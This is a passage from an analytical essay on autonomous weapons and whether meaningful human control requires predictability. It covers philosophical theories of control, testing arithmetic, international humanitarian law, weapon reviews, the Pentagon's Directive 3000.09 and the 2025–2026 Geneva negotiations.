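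The testers can't include these 200 trials in the rule of three, because they chose the conditions to provoke failures. If the remaining 100 random trials produce no failures, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%, compared with 1% for the full 300. That seems worthwhile if one of the ten suspicions is right. If none is, the testers have used two-thirds of their trials and are less likely to find the fault with the 100 left than they were with all 300.

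## Does meaningful human control require predictability?

Testers, handlers and engineers can reduce the chance that a weapon will surprise its user, but they can't eliminate it, so a commander who launches the weapon accepts some uncertainty about what it will do. Whether she still controls it depends on what control means. Some writers hold that she controls an attack only as far as she can foresee it. Others put more weight on whether the weapon responds to the right reasons, on the many people who shaped it, or on the limits she set before launch.

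### The argument that control requires foresight

The argument for a strict link between control and predictability is short.

1. To control an attack is to direct its effects, which means bringing about some effects and preventing others.
2. Nobody can direct effects that they cannot foresee.
3. So nobody controls an attack whose effects they cannot foresee.

Someone who pulls a lever without knowing what it does affects what happens next but doesn't control it. Control therefore requires some foresight, and much of the disagreement is about how much. An artillery officer knows that her shells will land within a certain distance of a crossroads, but not which shell will hit which truck. If control required knowing that, no army would ever have controlled its artillery.

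Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, start from two premises. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts her to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in a substantive sense. Roff and Moyes then list the elements of real control:

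- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use
- timely human action, and the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Predictable technology is the first requirement for meaningful human control, but it isn't enough. The user of a perfectly consistent weapon may still not know how it behaves or who is nearby, so she also needs that information.

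A supervisor who can intervene can manage with a less predictable weapon, provided she knows that the switch for stopping it will work. Suppose she neither expects nor wants 5% of the attacks a weapon begins, and she stops four out of five of these. One attack in 100 then goes wrong, the same share as for a weapon that nobody can stop and that surprises its user 1% of the time. When nobody can intervene, control depends more on how the weapon behaves and what its user knows.

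Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo applied this kind of reasoning to learning weapons in a 2022 paper on predictability, distinction and due care. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force at military targets, not civilians, and due care requires reasonable efforts to spare civilians. If the weapon acts alone, its user has to do most of this before launch. Taddeo and colleagues therefore ask, in their report on national security, whether people can foresee a system's outcomes when it is deployed, rather than whether those outcomes follow logically from how the system works.

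Suppose a commander confirms on Monday that a drone does not target ambulances. The drone keeps learning in the field, and by Thursday it treats white vans with aerials as command vehicles. Her check was sound, but the software has since changed, so she can no longer rely on the drone to distinguish ambulances from targets. She can hardly take precautions against a confusion she has no reason to suspect.

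Wood says that Blanchard and Taddeo object specifically to weapons that learn in the field. He adds that they define autonomous weapons rather strictly, which greatly affects their argument. Their objection doesn't apply to a drone whose developers freeze the software before launch. Wood also cites McFarland and Assaad, who hold that learning in the field calls for much stricter legal review but doesn't by default make a weapon unpredictable. A drone that only learns to hold its course in a crosswind, for example, will attack the same targets as before. The objection is convincing, though, for weapons that can change what they classify as a target.

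### Responding to the right reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained in 2018 that nobody had a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and they proposed one. Their theory builds on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an outcome if the mechanism that produces it is her own and responds to reasons.

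Their theory, which Wood sets out in his 2026 paper, has two conditions. "Tracking" requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as "this object is a tank". "Tracing" requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to a proper moral understanding held by at least one relevant person. If soldiers on a road throw down their rifles, a weapon that tracks reasons will stop attacking them. If a weapon keeps attacking, tracing leads to someone who understood what it was likely to do there and can answer for sending it.

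Tracking still requires prediction, but less about particular actions and more about how well the system recognises reasons. A taxi passenger can't predict each turn, because the driver reacts to traffic and closed roads, but she can expect to arrive at the station. Similarly, a commander might not know what a weapon will do but know that it will do whatever the reasons support. The theory requires somebody to be able to verify that prediction, which is harder than testing predictions about particular actions.

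Tracing doesn't require an explanation of the software. A commander who knows that a drone misidentifies bulldozers as tanks, and why that matters near a building site, may understand enough to answer for its use even if she can't explain how the network works.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

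Wood replies that people control many things that don't respond to moral reasons. In one example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous comes to visit. Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. In another example, a learning thermostat keeps the room feeling like 72°F to him, so it cools the room when he wears a thick sweater, which is bad for the colleague. Wood thinks that he controls the thermostat in both cases and that the failure is his if he forgets about the visit. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons.

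Wood extends this to a person who fires blindly into the air. She doesn't control exactly where the bullets land, but Wood thinks she clearly has meaningful control over her weapon and is using it criminally. Otherwise, he argues, a soldier would lose meaningful control whenever a gust of wind moved a bullet.

The thermostat example is a good argument against requiring tracking for every device. The shooter example is less convincing, because she decides when the gun fires but not whom it hits, so she doesn't control the attack. If that counts as meaningful control, requiring it would do little to protect the people below. The comparison with wind also works only because a trained soldier can usually allow for how far wind moves a bullet.

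### Different settings and many people

In a 2021 chapter, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini called for a "differentiated and prudential approach" to control. Wood cites it among works on how control depends on context and on a system's limitations. Under such an approach, no single level of control suits every weapon. A ship's gun might not need approval for each shot at missiles in mid-ocean, but might need it in a strait with many airliners overhead. Prudence would mean choosing closer control when in doubt.

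Varying the standard with the setting avoids a weakness of any single standard, which will be either too strict for a gun in mid-ocean or too lax for a drone over a town. But somebody has to classify the setting, and the setting can change. If a storm diverts airliners over the gun's patch of ocean, the mid-ocean rule no longer fits. The crew therefore has to anticipate changes in air traffic, even though it needs less foresight about each shot.

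The legal scholar Trabucco argues in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life. Designers exercise judgement when they choose the training data, the learning technique and the layout of the operator's screen. Commanders do so when they decide whether to deploy the weapon, set the area, time and types of target, and oversee maintenance and updates. Operators guide, observe and stop the weapon. Trabucco thinks operators may have the least control, and that a commander's constraints can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

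According to the article, no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Commanders must thoroughly understand the risks, but they don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet. This suggests that the foresight needed for control can belong to a group. The designers know that the drone confuses bulldozers with tanks, and the commander knows that a road crew is working in the valley. They can foresee the accident only by sharing what they know.

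However, the designers may assume that no commander would use the drone near a building site, while the commander assumes that the designers would have fixed such an obvious fault. Nobody has then controlled the risk, even though both have exercised judgement. Trabucco warns against assuming that control exists when it may not, and wants states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. For the valley, that could mean requiring one named person to compare the list of known faults with a current map before each launch.

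### Limits set before launch

Some advocates of meaningful human control want it to apply to every attack. Human Rights Watch, as Wood quotes it, wrote in 2016 that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood thinks this standard would rule out missile defences that have been in service for decades. It might also rule out older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, since each impact could count as an attack and nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads separate. Roff, another advocate, wrote in 2024 that meaningful human control had never been an argument for direct physical control of weapons, and that it concerned processes and rules that people create and govern.

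Wood's own theory distinguishes the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, from the "policy loop", in which people set them (both terms are Sean Welsh's). People need to be in the policy loop, where they can limit what a weapon does. Some limits come from the hardware. A drone with a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A timer can shut the weapon down after an hour, and the user chooses the area, time of day and target profile.

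Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. Its user can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. She can also require all the sensors to agree before it attacks, switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, add a camera, or load a list of markings that identify what it must never strike.

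Extra sensors help only if they make different mistakes. If three sensors each mistook a bulldozer for a tank one time in five, independently of one another, all three would do so at once only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, like a tank, so radar, sound and vibration sensors will tend to be wrong together. A camera provides a different kind of evidence, at least in clear weather.

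Wood calls the weapon "will-extending" when a competent user sets such limits. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one square of the map destroyed, and launches a weapon that can do this, each resulting attack is her own act. If the weapon hits a bulldozer despite her precautions, Wood holds that she still controlled it. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

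He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to give up their own judgement. His main example is decision-support software. The machine recommends a target, which frames everything the officer then thinks about it. If she trusts the software more than herself and defers to it, she has stopped acting as a moral agent, even though she formally makes every choice. So on Wood's theory, a drone that nobody can recall may be under better human control than a strike that a person approved. The testimony about Lavender, in which officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, makes this more plausible.

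Wood considers the objection that people also set the parameters of decision-support software. He answers that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement in advance, because she knows it will then be beyond her control, whereas the user of decision-support software gets involved only after the software has produced its answer. That describes a conscientious user of the weapon, but a tired commander can launch a drone with the default settings, or let software recommend the search area and target profile, and so offload the choices that are supposed to give her control. Wood accepts that not all decision-support systems are will-offloading, and it seems that not all uses of autonomous weapons are will-extending either.

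A more serious difficulty, which Wood and Rebera point out, is that users of an opaque weapon may not know what mistakes it could make or why, and so may be unable to set limits that prevent those mistakes. The user keeps the anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers because somebody has discovered that it misidentifies them as tanks. If nobody had discovered this, she would have no reason to avoid building sites.

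Limits on area and time are less vulnerable to this problem because they protect against mistakes that nobody has foreseen. If a drone stays in its area and stops on time, the chance that it harms a civilian can't exceed the chance that a civilian is there during that time, however badly its software otherwise behaves.

If an area of one square kilometre is empty of civilians at launch, and civilians then enter it at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − e^(−rt). The rate might be 2 per hour by day and 0.1 per hour at night.

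| Search | Chance that a civilian enters |
|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre, 10 minutes, at night | 1.7% |
| 1 square kilometre, 10 minutes, by day | 28% |
| 10 square kilometres, 10 minutes, at night | 15% |
| 1 square kilometre, 10 hours, at night | 63% |

The third row assumes that ten times the area has ten times as many visitors. None of these figures depends on how the drone recognises targets. By setting a small area and a short time, the commander can keep the risk low without understanding the software.

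Instead of predicting what an opaque system will do, she now has to predict who will enter the area and whether the limits will hold, both of which are easier to predict. If the drone leaves its area on one flight in 100, that adds at most one percentage point to the 1.7%. A simple device that the targeting software can't override, such as a separate timer that cuts the motor, would make the limits more dependable.

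### The drone in the tunnel

How much such limits help depends on whether Holland Michel or Wood is right about the tunnel-mapping drone. Holland Michel thinks its operators cannot foresee exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will meet. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers, and even of a fully deterministic computer, and that people need only predict what the drone will do in each situation it might meet.

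The two positions correspond to different parts of the same sum:

chance of a wrongful attack = sum over all situations of (chance of the situation × chance of a wrongful attack in it).

Wood asks about the second factor, while Holland Michel argues that nobody knows the first. For a drone that only makes maps, the second factor is zero in every situation, so the sum is zero.

Now suppose an army sends in an armed drone that attacks only people carrying long objects, including soldiers with rifles and civilians with crutches or shovels. The commander knows this rule, so she can predict what the drone will do in each situation, and it passes Wood's test. But perhaps one in 100 of the people it attacks will be civilians if enemy soldiers hold the tunnels, and it could be 60 in 100 if families are sheltering and digging there. She doesn't know who is in the tunnels, so she can't tell whether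 she is ordering an attack on soldiers or on refugees.

Predicting the drone's response to each situation is therefore not enough when some responses would be unacceptable and nobody knows how likely the situations that cause them are. The commander can sometimes address this by having a surveillance team find out who is in the tunnels, sending an unarmed drone first, or restricting the armed one to a section she knows civilians cannot reach. If she can do none of these, knowing the drone's rule is still valuable because it gives her a reason *not* to launch it, which a commander with an opaque drone might not have.

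With an opaque drone, the second factor is also uncertain. Wood objects to explanations given before launch because no usable list could cover every combination of conditions, and this objection applies equally to predicting how an opaque drone will respond to each situation. He accepts for the sake of argument that opacity might undermine such predictions, though he notes that extensive testing may reduce the problem. His reply to Holland Michel is therefore strongest for weapons with simple rules.

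The comparison with soldiers also supports a different conclusion from the one Wood draws. A commander can send soldiers into an unknown tunnel without having predicted their response to every situation, because she relies on them to recognise a situation that nobody mentioned, such as a family asleep behind a wall, and to stop or come back for orders. Sending them is tolerable because they respond to reasons, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. A drone that merely responds consistently to each input doesn't offer the same reassurance.

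### A mine, a dog, a lieutenant and a learning drone

Four cases show how these theories differ. A soldier lays an anti-personnel mine on a footpath and leaves it there. A handler sends a combat dog into a house where she believes a gunman is hiding. A commander orders a lieutenant to stop the enemy crossing a river, then loses radio contact with her. Another commander launches a drone that learns in the field, but limits it to one square kilometre and ten minutes. The table applies each theory to the cases.

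| Theory | Mine | Dog | Lieutenant | Learning drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of control | The device is predictable, but the user cannot know who will come or intervene | Predictable to its handler, who may be able to call it back, but not transparent | Not transparent and out of contact, but able to answer for what she does | Fails on predictable technology and on intervention |
| Tracking and tracing | Responds only to weight | Responds to commands but not to most of the reasons behind them | Responds to reasons and can refuse | Nobody can say which reasons it will respond to |
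| Control that varies with setting | Depends on who uses the path | Depends on who else is in the house | A broad order may suit open country better than a town | Depends on how empty the area is |
| Judgement over the whole life | Ends when the soldier walks away | Trainer, commander and handler all contribute | Continues, because she is making the judgements | Learning may undo the designers' judgements |
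| Extension of the user's will | Only while the user can foresee who will come | Yes, if the handler knows the dog well | Unclear, because the lieutenant has a will of her own | Outside the theory, which excludes field learning |

Control over the mine can fade even though its mechanism stays as simple and dependable as it was at the start. Suppose a civilian uses the path once every 30 days on average, and the soldier expects an enemy patrol tonight. The chance that a civilian comes along is about 3% in the first day, 63% within 30 days and almost 100% within a year. A mine that disarmed itself after one night would be under much better control but no more predictable as a device. Wood thinks armies can use anti-tank mines responsibly if they take proper precautions, and he notes that Frank Sauer, a critic of autonomous weapons, has discussed "ethical" mines of this kind.

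The dog's handler can control it without an explanation of its behavior, but only if she can predict what it will do. If the dog seized people at random, she might still control which house it entered, but she wouldn't control whom it attacked. Even if she knows that the dog will seize whoever it finds first, she may not know that a child is in the house, so her control over the outcome also depends on what she knows about the house.

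Mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve but not how, is the best counterexample to the claim that control requires predictability. *Meaningful Human Command* adds that this relies on "disciplined initiative", in which subordinates act on the commander's intent without waiting for new orders, and on mutual trust, which depends on competence for the task. To achieve the same goal, a lieutenant may blow up a bridge, block the road to it or persuade the local mayor to open a dam. Her commander can't predict which she will choose, and would command less well by requiring her to be predictable.

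But the commander can predict that the lieutenant will try to stop the crossing and won't massacre the villagers on the far bank. If she couldn't, her order would be reckless. She doesn't need to predict the method as closely because she knows more about the lieutenant's purposes and limits. The lieutenant also differs from any machine because she understands what she is doing and can answer for it. If the commander loses control of what happens at the river, another person still has it, whereas no one is in control of a drone once its commander isn't.

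The theories disagree most about the learning drone. Wood assumes that people have ultimate control over a weapon's program, which rules out weapons that learn in the field, and he thinks such weapons probably shouldn't be deployed at all. Yet his arguments about area and time apply to this drone as much as to any other. If the area is empty of civilians at night, the earlier calculation gives a risk of at most 1.7%, whatever the drone learns. Developers could also restore the tested version after each flight, so that the drone never had more than ten minutes to change.

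This answers part of Blanchard and Taddeo's objection, because the commander can distinguish between soldiers and civilians by choosing a place where there are only soldiers. But it doesn't protect everyone. Suppose that of 20 enemy soldiers in the area, two are badly wounded and three are trying to surrender. No boundary around the area will separate these five from the rest. The drone has to recognise them, and the commander can't know whether it will if its criteria for a target are still changing. She has limited how much harm the drone can do by containing it, but she hasn't directed which soldiers it attacks.

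### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

The claim that control requires predictability can mean several things, and the cases support some of these readings better than others. Predictability alone is clearly not enough for control. The mine is predictable as a device, and so is the armed drone that attacks anyone with a long object. A weapon that always killed everyone within a kilometre would be even more predictable. Knowing what a weapon will do gives someone control only if they know before launch, can change the time, place or target, and are free not to use the weapon.

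A user can have control without foreseeing each attack, as the artillery officer and the lieutenant's commander do. But in every case where control seems real, somebody can foresee the limits of what will happen. The artillery officer knows roughly how far her shells may stray, and the lieutenant's commander knows what the lieutenant would never do. The commander of the learning drone can rely on its boundary and its timer, so she controls where and when it attacks, but not whom.

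In places, Wood resists the idea that control requires predictability. He compares unpredictable autonomous weapons to fragmentation bombs, whose users cannot say where each fragment will go but still control the weapon. He argues that unpredictability implies a potential failure of distinction more than a lack of control. But bomb crews know roughly how far fragments fly, and would have much less control if the distance varied from ten metres to ten kilometres. Wood's own account of control also includes foresight. He writes that a system is under meaningful human control if its user knows it well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about" and knows how to narrow them.

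The remaining disagreement is partly about what the word "control" means. A person who launches an unpredictable weapon has control if the word means being the author of the attack, but not if it means being able to keep the attack within acceptable bounds. Either way, she should not have launched the weapon, and people can blame her for doing so. The second meaning seems more useful as a safeguard because it gives her a reason to stop before anyone dies, while the first mainly helps others decide whom to blame afterwards.

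The most plausible claim is that the necessary *degree* of predictability depends on the stakes. Suppose a commander will accept at most one wrongful death per 100 missions on average, and each mission involves one attack. Then

highest acceptable chance of a surprise = 0.01 ÷ average wrongful deaths per surprise.

In an almost empty desert, a surprise might kill 0.05 civilians on average, so she could accept a surprise in 20% of attacks. In a town, where it might kill four, she could accept only 0.25%. By the usual calculation for a clean test record, it would take 14 trials without a surprise to support the 20% limit and about 1,200 to support the 0.25% limit. Restricting where and when the weapon is used can therefore substitute for much of the testing.

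The calculation has weaknesses. It uses averages, which hide the danger that 50 identical drones will all fail in the same fog. It also depends on an estimate of how many people a surprise would kill, and an army that wants to use the drone may be tempted to estimate low. If the harm has no known upper limit, as with a weapon that might leave its area and attack a crowded city, nobody can make a reasonable estimate, and the commander can't know whether the weapon is predictable enough.

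High stakes can also favor using a less predictable weapon. When missiles are approaching a ship, its crew may be justified in switching on a gun that they can barely predict, because they will probably die if they don't. But the danger doesn't give them more control over the gun. A theory that lowered the standard of control whenever the need was urgent would obscure how much control the crew had given up. It would be clearer to say that the crew had a good reason to use a weapon they did not adequately control. That would also explain why they have a reason to switch it off as soon as the missiles stop coming.

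## What do the laws of war and current rules require?

Commanders can follow several central rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) only if they can foresee, at least roughly, what an attack will do. IHL therefore requires much of the foresight that control depends on, even though its main rules on attacks don't mention "control" over weapons. No treaty on the conduct of war requires a weapon to be explainable or lists predictability as a separate test.

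Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined it. The core rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, though states disagree about how much of the Protocol has become custom.

### Rules that presuppose foresight

Suppose a commander wants to launch a drone that nobody can call back. It will search a valley for an hour and attack any tank it finds. There is a village at one end of the valley.

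She can't follow the rule of distinction unless she has good reason to expect that the drone will distinguish tanks from tractors in this valley. The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as it requires. If the drone might leave the valley and attack vehicles in the next town, launching it could break this rule even if it hit only tanks.

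The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. If a commander expects a drone to destroy two tanks and thinks it very unlikely that anyone in a nearby village will be hurt, she can weigh one against the other. But if she knows only that the drone will kill between zero and 40 villagers, she has no expected harm to compare with the two tanks, so she can't conclude that the attack is proportionate.

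The rules on precautions require her to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military and to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that is off the loop. If a funeral procession enters the valley after 20 minutes, a supervisor who sees it has to halt the attack, but this commander may not see it and couldn't halt the drone if she did. It would be odd to blame her for that, so the more sensible reading is that she has to compensate before launch, by cutting the search to ten minutes or by using a weapon that someone can recall, if she has one.

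It is also unclear what counts as one attack. If launching the drone is the attack, she can assess all its strikes together. If each strike is a separate attack, she must foresee enough about each one to assess it in advance. The Protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle the question. The distinction matters little for a ten-minute search of a small area, but a drone that circles for a day will encounter situations that nobody could have assessed at launch.

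The ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with these rules because their effects are difficult to predict and limit, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Utrecht University's delegation argued to diplomats in September 2026 that the IHL duties on precautions and proportionality presume an ability to foresee what attacks will do, although predictability is not a separate requirement. Its remarks are recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of unofficial, machine-made transcripts.

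### Does any rule demand an explanation?

The commander needs adequate grounds for expecting the drone's effects to be lawful, and an explanation of its software is only one possible source of those grounds. International judges have assessed proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected from the information available at the time.

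In 1995 Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, ordered his forces to fire rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2007, partly because rockets of that type, fired from so far away, could not hit specific targets. The judges had to know how widely the rockets scattered, but not why. By the same reasoning, a commander could rely on good trials in similar valleys without understanding the neural network, and would be in a weaker position with a fluent explanation but no trials.

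An explanation of how a weapon works can still make a legal difference when a commander has no other adequate grounds for predicting what it will do. Suppose the army tested the drone only in deserts, and the commander wants to use it in a snowy forest. If the drone follows a simple rule, she might be able to work out how it would behave there. If it relies on an opaque network and there have been no relevant trials, she may have no adequate grounds for predicting its behavior, and then she can't lawfully launch it.

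Explanations may also affect whether an officer has met the duty to verify a target. If her screen shows within a second that the label "rocket launcher" is based on a shadow, and she approves the strike anyway, she has hardly done everything feasible. But the duty covers every available source of information, and independent evidence will often be more useful than an explanation. Officers who used Lavender described a 20-second check of a target's sex. It is hard to see how that could satisfy the duty when there was time to do more.

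The Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, and a similar presumption protects schools, houses and places of worship. A label alone can hide a doubt that a confidence figure or an honest explanation would reveal. But the presumption helps only if someone has a doubt, and the staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab were reportedly confident in their outdated record.

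The Protocol places its duties on people who plan or decide on attacks, so somebody must have reasons for launching a particular weapon at a particular place and time. An artillery officer can give such reasons without being able to say why one shell fell ten metres to the left of another. Requiring reasons from a person who orders a killing therefore doesn't mean that test statistics are never enough, as a critic might argue.

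### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

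The answers for a drone with a neural network depend on where people use it, whereas those for a rifle hardly change from one country to another. A useful review of the drone would therefore attach conditions, such as "against armoured vehicles on open ground by day". The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from trials. Reviewers also have time to study explanations of the drone's outputs, and may learn from them that it treats dirt tracks as a sign of tanks. Article 36 doesn't require this, but a reviewer who skipped it might miss a circumstance in which the weapon is unlawful.

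Software updates complicate reviews. Retraining a drone's network on new images could change what it attacks, while a new battery display would not. Many updates fall in between, such as compressing the network to save power, which might alter a few of its classifications in fog. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, the United Kingdom wanted a new review whenever a change had a "material" effect on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, because reviewers already know that standard. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair then adopted the word throughout his draft.

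Article 36 also doesn't require states to publish their reviews or show them to anyone. Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. Software that only recommends targets may also escape review. Some lawyers regard it as a "means or method of warfare", which Article 36 covers, but an army can argue that, like a map, it isn't a weapon.

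### The Pentagon's directive and the Red Cross's proposal

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies similar ideas as national policy. The 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, but the interface need not explain why the weapon chose a target. Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works as anticipated, even against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from these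 approvals, and the deputy secretary can waive them for an urgent military need.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for three binding international rules on autonomous weapons. States would ban unpredictable ones, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation, with enough human supervision to intervene in time. The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain its effects. The commander would therefore have to explain the weapon's *effects*. If it is enough to know that the drone confuses bulldozers with tanks and is bad at avoiding fog, she can learn this from trials. But hardly any weapon that uses deep learning would pass if she had to follow the network's path from image to label.

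The ban on targeting people covers even perfectly predictable weapons, such as a sentry gun that shoots everyone who crosses a line. The practical argument for the ban is that a sensor may have trouble telling a wounded or surrendering soldier, who is legally protected, from one who is fighting. The ethical argument is that a machine should not decide who dies, however accurate it is. An opponent could reply that a very accurate weapon might spare more people than frightened soldiers would. Better evidence about accuracy could weaken the practical argument but not the ethical one.

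### The Geneva draft of December 2025

Diplomats have worked on a text in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which reports to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, records wording the group had provisionally agreed on and leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

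Its most important sentence for predictability bans the use of these weapons when nobody can foresee and contain what they will do in an attack to the extent that IHL requires in the circumstances. Because this ties the ban to existing law, a state could say that it had accepted no new obligations. The test also depends on the circumstances, so the same drone could be allowed in an empty desert but banned in a town.

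The draft then lists measures that states "should" take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. This measure addresses the drone that learns to attack white vans between Monday and Thursday. States should also restrict use to "military objects". Read literally, this restriction would keep these weapons from attacking people, although its stated purpose is to protect civilians.

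Under a further measure, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism for destroying or disabling itself. The "or" would allow a weapon to operate off the loop, with no one able to intervene, as long as it had a timer to disable it.

Explanation is only a small part of the draft. States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", along with guidance and training, and should use testing and instruction to ensure that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. They should also reduce automation bias as far as possible. An interface that gave a convincing reason for every target might satisfy the interface provision while making automation bias worse.

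| | Pentagon directive (2023) | ICRC proposal | GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | National policy, partly open to waiver | Proposed binding rules | Provisional wording, legal nature undecided |
| Foresight | Weapons must work as anticipated in realistic tests | Ban if users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain the effects | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
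| Explanation | Interface that trained operators readily understand | Users must be able to explain effects | Understandable interfaces, training and testing |
| Attacks on people | Possible after senior approval | Banned | Use "should" be restricted to military objects |
| Off-the-loop use | Possible within set limits | Hard to reconcile with the supervision it asks for | Possible if the weapon disables itself |

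The Geneva draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. If people approved the targets, as the armed forces say, the draft does not cover Lavender or Maven, the systems whose role in recent strikes is best documented. The ordinary rules on attacks still bind the people who use these systems.

### The dispute over "explainable"

The December draft did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in a January consultation raised earlier agreed language on predictability. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026) that people can't understand a weapon's effects without these qualities, and asked the group to restore the text on them. All four words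 were back in paragraph 40(c) of the chair's draft by the time the group met for its last session, from 31 August to 4 September.

Delegations disagreed about these terms on 2 September. Mexico, Spain, Peru and Panama wanted to keep the wording, and Spain called the concepts cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Ukraine supported "predictable" and "reliable" as common sense, arguing that any responsible user of a weapon would want both. Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", which France had also proposed. Some delegations doubted that the terms had anything to do with existing law.

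The qualifier in "sufficiently predictable" seems right, because how much predictability a commander needs depends on the stakes. But someone still has to say what the predictability must be sufficient for. Australia reasonably answered that the system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful.

The United Kingdom also wanted to drop "traceable". Its delegate said that engineers use the word for reconstructing a system's data, history and decisions, and that it does not usually mean tracing an attack back to a responsible person. She thought "explainable" would cover the idea. But a system can have either property without the other. Investigators can replay a drone's sensor data from a full log even if nobody can explain its network. If the drone produces reasons but keeps no records, they have no way to test those reasons.

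Utrecht University's delegation, which also represented the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed covering the substance of the four words elsewhere in the text instead of debating the words themselves. It argued that the ban on effects nobody can anticipate already covers predictability, that the passages on testing, stable performance and biased data cover reliability, and that the requirement for people to understand a weapon's use and effects covers explainability. Traceability had the least support in the text, so the delegation suggested adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that allow them to review how a weapon functioned.

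This argument is convincing for predictability, because the law is about the effects of an attack, but only partly convincing for explainability. People can understand a weapon without an explanation of its decisions, so requiring understanding is different from requiring explainability. It may also be better, because explanations often persuade people without informing them. The proposal on logs was probably the most valuable part, because logs can help an investigation even if no one could have stopped the weapon.

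On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new draft that kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile, the University of Nottingham and Stop Killer Robots all objected, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session. The Nottingham delegate offered definitions of all four terms and thought the remaining three were incomplete on their own.

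Another change in the same paragraph got less attention. The older text asked states to ensure that people understood the weapons. The chair said this was difficult to ensure, so the new text asked only that understanding be possible. A state could meet the new version by providing an accurate manual, even if no soldier had read it. The Patriot officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 shows why this difference matters. Sri Lanka and Stop Killer Robots also worried that the words "as feasible" in a neighbouring paragraph on human judgement could let an army treat close control as impractical in intense fighting.

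The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some states rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it implied a treaty, and he feared that using "should" instead would weaken existing duties. Austria, Germany, Brazil and others regretted the removal but accepted the package.

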